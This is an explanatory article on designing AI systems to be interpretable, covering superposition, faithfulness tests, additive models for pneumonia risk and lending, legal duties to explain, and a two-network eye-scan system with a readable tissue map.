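# Designing AI systems to be interpretable: separate parts, restricted behaviour and human concepts

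## What it means to build a system so that people can understand it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI system produces its outputs and predict what it will do. Most of today's powerful systems are hard to interpret. Their makers choose a general structure and a training method, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers that no person wrote. Researchers can try to work out what a finished system does, using a method that played no part in building it. The account this produces is called a post-hoc explanation. Researchers can instead build a system so that people can read some of its working parts, which makes it interpretable by design.

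For decades, designing for interpretability mostly meant building small statistical models, such as a weighted sum of a patient's test results. Large neural networks are hard to understand, and attempts to design interpretable ones are more recent.

### Neural networks

A neural network performs many simple calculations, arranged in layers. In the standard arrangement, which Wolfram describes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, a number that stays fixed after training. The neuron adds up the results, adds another number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. A common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron using this function receives 2 and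 3, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. The total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second input falls from 3 to 1, the total and the output are both 1.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify which intermediate steps the network should use. Wolfram trained a network with only about 100 adjustable numbers to reproduce a simple curve, plotted every intermediate value, and still found the way it computed the answer very complicated. When he trained it again from a different random start, he got a different network.

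### Superposition

A single neuron often doesn't seem to stand for one concept, meaning something a person can recognise and name, and this makes a network harder to understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that single neurons mix several.

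Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with a network that has only two units to record how much red, green and blue a colour contains. Giving red the pair (1, 0) and blue the pair (0, 1) would leave no room for green. All three fit if they are placed at equal angles round a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Each unit then helps to represent more than one of them, but different colours can produce the same pair. A dark red with one-third red and no green or blue is recorded as (1/3, 0). So is a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the second coordinates cancel. This ambiguity disappears if no colour contains more than two of the three ingredients, so superposition works when few concepts are present at once.

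Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared. When features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

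That doubt has grown. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its classic examples, including one he had helped to find. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain mysterious. He notes that these percentages depend on what counts as "one job". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

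If these results hold up, tangled neurons are a weaker reason to redesign networks than they seemed in 2022. But the number of neurons is still a problem. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and being able to read each of a million parts isn't enough to understand the whole model.

### Learning from reward

Systems that act, such as game players and robots, are often trained by reinforcement learning. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

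The agent also has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest. A diner who always orders the same favourite dish never finds out whether another is better. Exploration lets agents discover good strategies that no programmer thought of, which also makes them hard to predict. A reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing does not specify how to win. The agent's overseer, the person or trusted system that judges its actions, may see that a move works without understanding its purpose.

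### Explaining afterwards and building in

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), offers a usable test for telling the two approaches apart. A system is interpretable by design (the survey's term is "intrinsically" interpretable) if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

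A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to detect a concept from a network's activations. For example, a probe might detect with high accuracy that a network is processing a negative review. The concept may be present in the activations without the network using it, and because the probe is post-hoc, removing it doesn't affect the network. A network can instead be designed to compute a score for "negative wording" and base its verdict only on such scores. Because the score is part of the design, changing it can change the verdict.

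Some systems are only partly readable. A designer may add a side channel, a path that carries unlabelled information around the readable part, because the system performs better with it. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as interpretable by design, although the explanation then matches the behaviour less closely. That seems generous, because a readable component can pass the test and yet carry only a small share of what determines the output. For any such system, it is therefore useful to ask how much goes through the readable part.

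The survey sorts existing designs under five principles: functional transparency (operations with a clear mathematical meaning), concept alignment (internal variables that match human concepts), representational decomposability (separate internal spaces for separate factors), explicit modularization (distinct modules, with a visible choice of which ones run) and latent sparsity induction (training that pushes an ordinary network to use few connections or activations). These principles concern the internal workings of language models. A coarser division into four measures is more useful for AI systems in general, including agents.

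One way to make a system understandable is to separate it into parts that affect one another only through a defined interface, the information that passes from one part to the next. Engineers call this encapsulation. In a restaurant where waiters pass written slips to the kitchen, for example, a manager can tell by reading the slip whether a wrong dish came from the order or the cooking.

A designer can also make a system easier to predict by restricting what it may do. In the same way, a bus on a fixed route is easier to predict than a taxi, even for someone who knows nothing about either driver.

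A system can also be confined to human concepts. If a house surveyor must fill in entries for damp, roof and wiring before naming a price, the buyer can see which entry lowered it. The risk is that a fixed list of human concepts could exclude something the system needs. Elhage and colleagues note that a system that predicts how proteins fold might depend on some chemical structure that no person yet understands.

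The remaining measure is to build an interpreter, a separate tool or model that describes what another system is doing, much as a garage's diagnostic reader plugs into a car and turns fault codes into words. Most interpreters are post-hoc by the survey's test, because removing them leaves the system unchanged, just as unplugging the reader leaves the engine unchanged. They are design measures in a looser sense, because someone builds the interpreter for this purpose and can train and check it.

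### Faithfulness

An explanation can be clear and persuasive even if it is wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the system actually computes. Testing faithfulness means changing something and checking whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect.

Suppose a model predicts that a parcel will take 7 hours to arrive, and someone explains the figure as two hours for each of the van's three stops plus one hour for rain: 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The arithmetic is correct and the reasons are plausible. If the explanation is also faithful to the model, the prediction should rise to 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 hours when we raise the number of stops to five and change nothing else. But it stays at 7, because the model multiplies the distance, 70 kilometres, by 0.1 and ignores stops. Longer routes tend to have more stops, so the explanation fitted past records well enough, and the error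 appeared only when we changed the number of stops without changing the distance.

The same test works inside a network. Researchers ablate a neuron or a group of neurons, meaning they switch it off or hold its activation at its average value, and compare the new output with the one their explanation predicts. A single correct prediction shows only that the explanation is right about that change, so a serious test needs many changes, preferably including some for which a rival explanation predicts a different output.

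A plausible explanation of a model can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that common post-hoc methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Accurate explanations are easier to get when a model is built to be readable. If a model literally adds two hours per stop, for example, that rule correctly explains how it treats stops. Explanations of such models still need testing, however. Gao and colleagues note that a sparse or modular structure can still contain parts with no stable meaning, and that explanations from these designs may also look right while misrepresenting the computation.

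### What it costs

The drawback people raise most often is lower accuracy. If all information must pass through a bottleneck, such as a layer of named concepts, the prediction can't use anything those concepts leave out. Researchers disagree about how often this matters, and some hold that for many tasks accuracy need not suffer.

Computing power can be a larger obstacle, because networks with most of their connections removed run inefficiently on current hardware, which manufacturers optimise for dense arithmetic. People also have to choose the concepts, define the interfaces and label the data. Labelling 10,000 images for 20 concepts each takes 200,000 judgements.

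These designs can leave some behaviour unexplained, which is the drawback that is easiest to overlook. A system may have a readable interface between two opaque networks, or a labelled concept may carry information beyond its label, a problem known as leakage. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tried most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, so it is uncertain how well they would work in larger systems.

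### Is opacity a choice?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that where one appears to be, someone chose to leave it that way. People build software for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose before they use it, so they must have reasons, which others can demand and examine. He does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aircraft systems are complex and still come with robust safety guarantees. Mathematical limits restrict what anyone can establish by analysing an arbitrary program, but engineers can design programs that avoid those limits and support inspection. Kroll calls it malpractice for those who control a technology to use it when it is inadequate.

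This is a strong case for designing systems to support analysis, but a weaker one for reading their inner workings. Kroll thinks explanations of mechanism often turn into "just-so" stories, and cares more about records of design decisions and careful testing against the world. A lender could satisfy much of what he asks with a model whose arithmetic nobody can follow. He grants that learned systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, but denies that this excuses anyone.

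An opposing view is that some useful computations have no short description. Rao (2025) makes part of this precise in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measuring a system's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. If an explanation shorter than that program matched the system on every input, it would itself be a shorter program for the system, which is a contradiction. So any explanation simpler than the system must be wrong on at least one input. This result alone doesn't determine which inputs the explanation gets wrong or by how much. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and still be accurate on those inputs.

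AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, a ratio of at least a billion to one. A summary that short leaves out the unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. Wolfram goes further and doubts that there will ever be a "general narrative explanation" of what trained systems do, though he expects limited pockets of order.

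One of Wolfram's own experiments shows that a system can be hard to understand because of the method used to find it, even when the task has a simple solution. He took a grid of cells, each following one of two simple rules, and made random changes to search for an arrangement whose pattern would survive exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded, but it usually found an intricate arrangement that just happened to work. It would normally miss a simple solution that a person could construct by putting a single cell's rule in the right place.

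This matters for design because Rao's theorem is about explaining a given system, and a designer can build a different one. If a simpler system does the job equally well, it needs no compressed explanation. If it does the job worse, the error is in its performance instead of in the explanation. AI Frontiers quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago. People can find out how many real tasks are like this one, and how many are like Wolfram's grid, only by trying to build the simpler system.

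## Small readable models in medicine and lending

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

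The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to help decide who should be in hospital. If it followed this rule, it could have recommended sending asthma patients home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. They chose logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It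 had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

### Adding up a patient's risk

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a generalized additive model, which gives each patient a score:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is the patient's record, xᵢ is one feature, such as age, and f₀ is a baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve, learned during training, that turns that feature's value into a number of points. The sign Σ means the model adds up the points for all 46 features in this dataset. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model can learn other shapes, such as the age curve here, which is flat up to 50, climbs quickly between 66 and 90, and then levels off.

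The score F converts into a probability of death, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), where e is about 2.718. A score of 0 means a 50% risk, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%, close to the average in this dataset. Each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

Consider an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5°C. The baseline is about −2.2, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. Suppose that asthma subtracts 0.3, which is an invented figure, and that the patient's other features add up to zero. Then:

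F = −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 − 0.3 = −1.15, so p = 1 / (1 + e^1.15) ≈ 24%

A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which raises the score to −0.85 and the predicted risk to 30%. If the doctor redraws the term so that asthma adds 0.3, the score becomes −0.55 and the risk 37%. Neither change alters the other terms. This is encapsulation on a small scale, because each feature affects the result only through the points it contributes.

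The doctor can't work out the right correction from the records, because most of the asthma patients in them received intensive care. Correcting the model would probably also lower its measured accuracy, since the patients in the test set had the same kind of care, so anyone who chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would pick the dangerous one. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The new model would probably treat asthma by itself as raising the risk.

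The curves also exposed problems that the 1990s project hadn't recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate looked strange because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

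A curve that describes the model exactly can still mislead readers about medicine. For example, predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity or insurance, but they can't rule out an accident of the data or the influence of a correlated feature. They also warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change other curves. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could therefore have a different result from editing the asthma term, because the model could attribute part of the asthma effect to a related feature, such as wheezing.

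### Pairs of features

A purely additive score gives each feature the same effect whatever the values of the others. This doesn't fit cancer, which raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The model can allow for such cases with terms that depend on two features at once:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can view each new term as a heat map, with one feature along each side and colour showing the points for each combination of values. With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much each explained of what the simpler model had missed, and kept only 10.

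They consider heat maps readable, but *BAM* (2026) argues that pairwise terms can have complicated shapes that make a model hard to interpret intuitively. Its method forces every pairwise term into the shape of an ellipse, which people can read from a few learned numbers. Pairwise terms also complicate repairs. If a model had a term for asthma and age together, setting the asthma curve to zero would leave that term in place.

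### Accuracy in the original study

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with logistic regression and two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models. They also ran a much larger test, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died (or, in the larger test, returned) than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

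| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Using a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy on these tasks. The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically level with LogitBoost on readmission. Part of its lead over logistic regression came from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for logistic regression, and training the additive model on those ranges instead of the exact values lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

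The table has no neural network, although the 1990s project had rejected neural networks in particular. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them near 0.86, about level with the best additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also describes the new model as equal to the best of the old networks. But the 2015 paper didn't try an additive model on another of the project's pneumonia datasets, where neural networks had their largest advantage, with one scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression.

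The readmission model has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one. Doctors can still read a single prediction by sorting the terms by the points each contributes. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. For another, they were six drugs, mostly for cancer and its treatment. Together these added more than 1.5 points, which multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. Sorting explains individual predictions well, but a mistake like the asthma rule could go unnoticed in a term that rarely ranks near the top.

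### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from cases like this that people should design readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). She expects after-the-fact explanation to perpetuate bad practice and thinks it could cause catastrophic harm to society. Her criticism covers tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson argue that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless it is absolutely necessary, and they doubt that it ever is. They also observe that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

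One objection to readable models is that they might make more mistakes, which can be fatal in medicine. Rudin answers that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models, of the kinds under consideration, whose error is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. If this set is large and varied, it may well include a readable model.

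Suppose a lender's past borrowers with high card balances nearly always had recent late payments too. One model might use only the balances, another only the late payments, and a neural network might combine both with 20 other features. If all three predict defaults correctly 80% of the time, the lender loses no accuracy by choosing one of the simple models. Such ties are likely when the outcome depends on events that aren't in the records, such as a future illness or divorce. No model can predict these events, so all the models soon reach the same limit on accuracy.

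This makes it plausible that a readable model exists, but does not guarantee it. A thousand equally good models could all be complicated, and even if one were readable, nobody might find it. The argument therefore needs evidence from actual datasets.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On records from Broward County, Florida, three short rules predicted re-arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

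This is good evidence that courts don't need to rely on a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is opaque for a different reason. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but its formula could be fairly simple.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to explain opaque models of home-equity loans. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model with readable intermediate scores, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

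### Where the features already mean something

All these successes involve tables in which each column already means something to a person. In the pneumonia data, even the chest X-rays were recorded as findings such as "lung collapse". Interpreting the images would have needed a complicated model, but someone had already done that, so the additive model only had to weigh the findings.

Small readable models are harder to build from raw images and text than from tables. A curve showing how risk depends on the brightness of the 4,000th pixel would be useless, because that pixel shows something different whenever the patient moves. A word's meaning likewise depends on the words around it. Rudin's argument extends beyond tables to computer vision, but readable models for images usually need a neural network to find the meaningful parts first, for instance through a layer of named concepts, and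 that network may be opaque.

Readable models don't always perform best on tabular data. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compared models of childhood asthma attacks in coastal Virginia, using air pollution, temperature and neighbourhood conditions. Its sparse models, which keep only a few terms, were easier to explain than a neural network but predicted less well.

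The same study shows that a readable model can be too simple to give a sensible explanation. In a standard linear model, sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, appeared to protect children. The sparse models, which were also readable but included pairs of features, estimated a relative risk about 10% higher, and the apparent protection disappeared. In these models, sulphur dioxide and high temperature together raised the risk by more than expected from their separate effects, which may account for part of the change.

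For tables of meaningful features, it makes sense to try a readable model first and measure how much accuracy it loses. *BAM* and the Virginia study both indicate that the loss depends on which interactions the model includes. If the readable model is still less accurate, someone has to weigh the extra errors against the chance of catching a mistake like the asthma rule, which the test data would not reveal.

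### Legal duties to explain

Lawmakers have given organisations another reason to use readable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital, so this article doesn't itself require an explanation for the borrower or patient. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

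A provider could meet this duty without building a readable model, because an opaque system with good documentation and a post-hoc explanation tool could count as "sufficiently transparent". A readable model, however, makes it easier to show that deployers can interpret the output. The Commission planned to develop guidelines during 2026 on applying the high-risk requirements, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

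The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. In the Act's original 2024 text, Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

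US lenders already have a more specific duty to explain refusals. Under Regulation B (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)), a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored and include every principal one.

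The commentary accepts a method that suits additive models very well. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 180 and the lender refuses someone who scored 140:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
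| Card balances | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | none |

The principal reasons are card balances and payment history, and the lender can find them by subtraction alone. A neural network has no separate score for each factor, so a lender that uses one must estimate the contributions with another method, and the estimates may not reflect how the network produced its score. Pairwise terms cause a similar but smaller problem, because someone has to decide how to divide a pair's points between its two factors.

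A lender that refuses an applicant must give its reasons, but not a full explanation. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short or explaining why the factor matters. The reasons also depend on which model the lender uses. Two lenders using equally accurate models from the same Rashomon set could refuse the same person for different reasons, and each would be describing its own model accurately.

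The CFPB had issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. The later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the reasons in the agency's sample checklist if those didn't accurately describe the case. In May 2025 the agency withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025) that calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the regulation, not the circulars. But the CFPB also said in the notice that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, which may leave lenders with less incentive to choose a model whose reasons they can check.

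## Separate parts with a readable interface: eye scans and self-driving cars

Additive models suit data whose columns already mean something to people. An eye scan consists of millions of brightness values, so a neural network has to find the meaningful parts before anyone can weigh them. Designers can still make such a system partly readable by splitting it into two networks, where the first network's output is the second's input and is in a form that a doctor can inspect.

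The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built the best-known system of this kind. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes it. Most newer eye models work differently, but the tests of this system are still useful because the researchers also trained a single network for the same task and tried the two-part system on an unfamiliar scanner.

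### A map between two networks

The system analyses scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT). An OCT machine shines near-infrared light into the eye and builds a three-dimensional picture of the retina from the reflections, much as ultrasound does with sound. Clinicians use these scans to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist.

A mapping network labels every point in the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover normal tissue, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. A referral network then receives this map of labels but not the scan. It recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only, and also estimates the probability of each of ten diagnoses.

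De Fauw and colleagues divided the work this way because eye scans vary for two unrelated reasons. Different machines produce different images of the same tissue, and a disease looks different from patient to patient. They expected a single network to need far more labelled scans, because it would have to learn both kinds of variation together. In their design, the mapping network handles the variation between machines and the referral network handles the variation between patients.

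To train the mapping network, eye specialists coloured in the tissues by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. This took as much work as colouring in about 21 complete scans. The trained network then produced maps for 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, and the referral network learned from those maps and the patients' clinical labels.

Some parts of a scan are too unclear for anyone to be sure what tissue they show. The researchers therefore trained five copies of each network from different random starts. The system produces five maps of each scan, which agree where the image is clear and can differ where it is ambiguous. Each of the five referral networks processes all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

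### What a doctor can check

DeepMind (2018) presented the map as a response to the "black box" problem, since clinicians need to know why a system makes a recommendation. If the system recommends an urgent referral and its map shows fluid under the retina, a doctor can open the same slice of the original scan and check whether the fluid is there. The viewer also shows the volume and thickness of each tissue, and lets the doctor switch between the five maps. If a blurred scan has produced a nonsensical map, the doctor can ignore the recommendation.

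Checks like these matter most in difficult cases, which are common. The eight experts in the study all agreed on only 63.5% of patients, even when they had the scan, a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes.

A doctor can see fluid on the map, but not how the mapping network recognised it or how much it affected the recommendation. Someone could test the fluid's effect by relabelling it as healthy tissue and running the referral network again. Because such a change can alter the recommendation, the system is interpretable by design, although both networks are opaque.

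Leakage could also happen in a subtler way. The referral network learned from the mapping network's output, not from maps drawn by doctors, so it could have learned to exploit the mapping network's typical mistakes. Suppose the mapping network regularly labelled a certain kind of scar as fluid with a ragged edge. The referral network could learn to treat ragged "fluid" as a scar and make the right recommendation, but the map would mislead a doctor.

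### Accuracy, and a second scanner

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral for each. Its referral was wrong for 5.5% of them. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which was not statistically significantly different from the system's error rate. The other six experts had error rates of 10% to 24.1%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*. When the experts also had the photographs and notes, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

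The single network, which went straight from the raw scan to a referral, also had an error rate of 5.5%. Using the readable map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy here, though specialists had to spend time labelling tissue. The task suited a map because doctors already knew which tissues mattered and chose the labels to distinguish the relevant diagnoses.

The researchers then tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The mapping network labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of retina, and nearly half of the recommendations were wrong. The five maps also differed sharply from one another, which a doctor could have noticed without knowing the right diagnosis. The team added 152 partly labelled scans from the new machine, retrained the mapping network on old and new scans, and left the referral network unchanged.

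| Scanner and mapping network | Patients | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Original scanner | 997 | 5.5% |
| New scanner, before retraining | 116 | 46.6% |
| New scanner, after retraining | 116 | 3.4% |

The last figure represents only four errors, so it doesn't show that the system worked better on the new scanner than on the old one. Five specialists who also had the patients' notes made between two and four errors each. The improvement was smaller with a third make of scanner, where adding six labelled scans lowered the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

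Retraining only one part saved a lot of work, because the team needed no new scans with confirmed referral decisions. The result is also evidence against serious leakage. If the referral network had depended heavily on the old mapping network's particular mistakes, it would probably have done badly with a retrained one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both mapping networks were trained on many of the same scans and could make some of the same mistakes.

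A small calculation shows how a fault in one part can ruin the output of another. Let m be the share of maps that are wrong, g the referral network's error rate on good maps, and b its error rate on bad ones. The overall error rate is:

(1 − m) × g + m × b

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of maps are wrong and that the referral network errs on 2% of good maps and 40% of bad ones. Among 1,000 patients, it makes 900 × 0.02 = 18 errors on good maps and 100 × 0.40 = 40 on bad ones, an overall error rate of 5.8%. If a new scanner makes 90% of the maps wrong, the total rises to 2 + 360 = 362 errors, or 36.2%, although the referral network hasn't changed.

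The same separation helps people find the fault. In the original 1,000 cases, someone who compared the maps with the scans would find that 40 of the 58 errors began with a bad map. Engineers would then know that better referral training on good maps could remove at most 18 errors. With a single network, they would have a similar list of errors but no maps to show where each one began.

### What later eye models do

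De Fauw and colleagues note that a map with one label per point can't record gradual features, such as the degree of inflammation, and may lack information needed for other diagnoses. They suggest allowing several labels per point or adding channels for continuous measurements.

DeepMind's next eye system, described in *Using AI to predict retinal disease progression* (Yim, Chopra and colleagues, 2020), was designed to predict whether patients with a severe form of macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within six months. One network received the tissue map and another the raw scan, and the system combined their predictions. The raw scan was included so that the system could detect "other subtle changes" that might be risk factors. But it is a side channel around the map, so a doctor who looks only at the map can't tell how much of the predicted risk came from the raw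 scan.

The side channel may not have been necessary. *Automated large-scale prediction of exudative AMD progression using machine-read OCT biomarkers* reports a model for the same task that uses measurements a program has read from the scans. The model's AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.745 for the DeepMind system. But the two systems were tested on different patients, and the newer model's uncertainty range, 0.716 to 0.98, includes the DeepMind system's AUC.

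A more direct comparison also favours an intermediate map, though weakly. In *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of classifier on 14,327 scan images, with and without first dividing them into regions. Averaged over seven categories, the classifier found 62.55% of cases without the division, 72.90% when each layer was coloured in, and 71.36% when the boundaries were traced. Overall accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, and the paper gives two different p-values for the main comparison, one just below the usual significance threshold and one just above it. The researchers also point out that colouring in a layer discards its internal detail. The simplified images may have been easier to learn from, which could explain the higher score.

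The field has nevertheless moved towards foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, which also comes partly from Moorfields. The team trained one version on 904,170 photographs of the retina and another on 736,442 OCT images, all without diagnostic labels. It then adapted each version to individual diseases using a smaller number of labelled examples.

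RETFound has no tissue map between the image and the prediction. It therefore lacks a readable interface, but it can use patterns that nobody thought to label. For example, it could predict heart failure within three years from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.794. A map with labels that doctors chose for eye referrals might have left out the patterns it used.

Some newer systems still work in stages but give people less to read between them. *Full end-to-end diagnostic workflow automation of 3D OCT* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOCUS, which checks the quality of a scan, looks for abnormalities and then names the disease. It combines predictions from separate slices, giving more weight to those with clearer evidence. Its F1 score for naming diseases, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 93.49%, compared with 91.35% for clinicians. A clinician could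 learn from the intermediate results that a scan was poor or abnormal, but not which tissues led to the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier systems, including the one from Moorfields, for often depending on standardised, high-quality scans or on explicit tissue maps. The failure on the second scanner supports this criticism, although retraining fixed it with little effort. Giving up the map hasn't solved the problem of performance across different scanners either, which *Representation learning from OCT images* (Tabia, Sidibé and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists as unresolved. Tabia and colleagues also find that the heat maps used to explain newer models often highlight broad areas instead of specific signs of disease, and don't reflect the model's internal reasoning.

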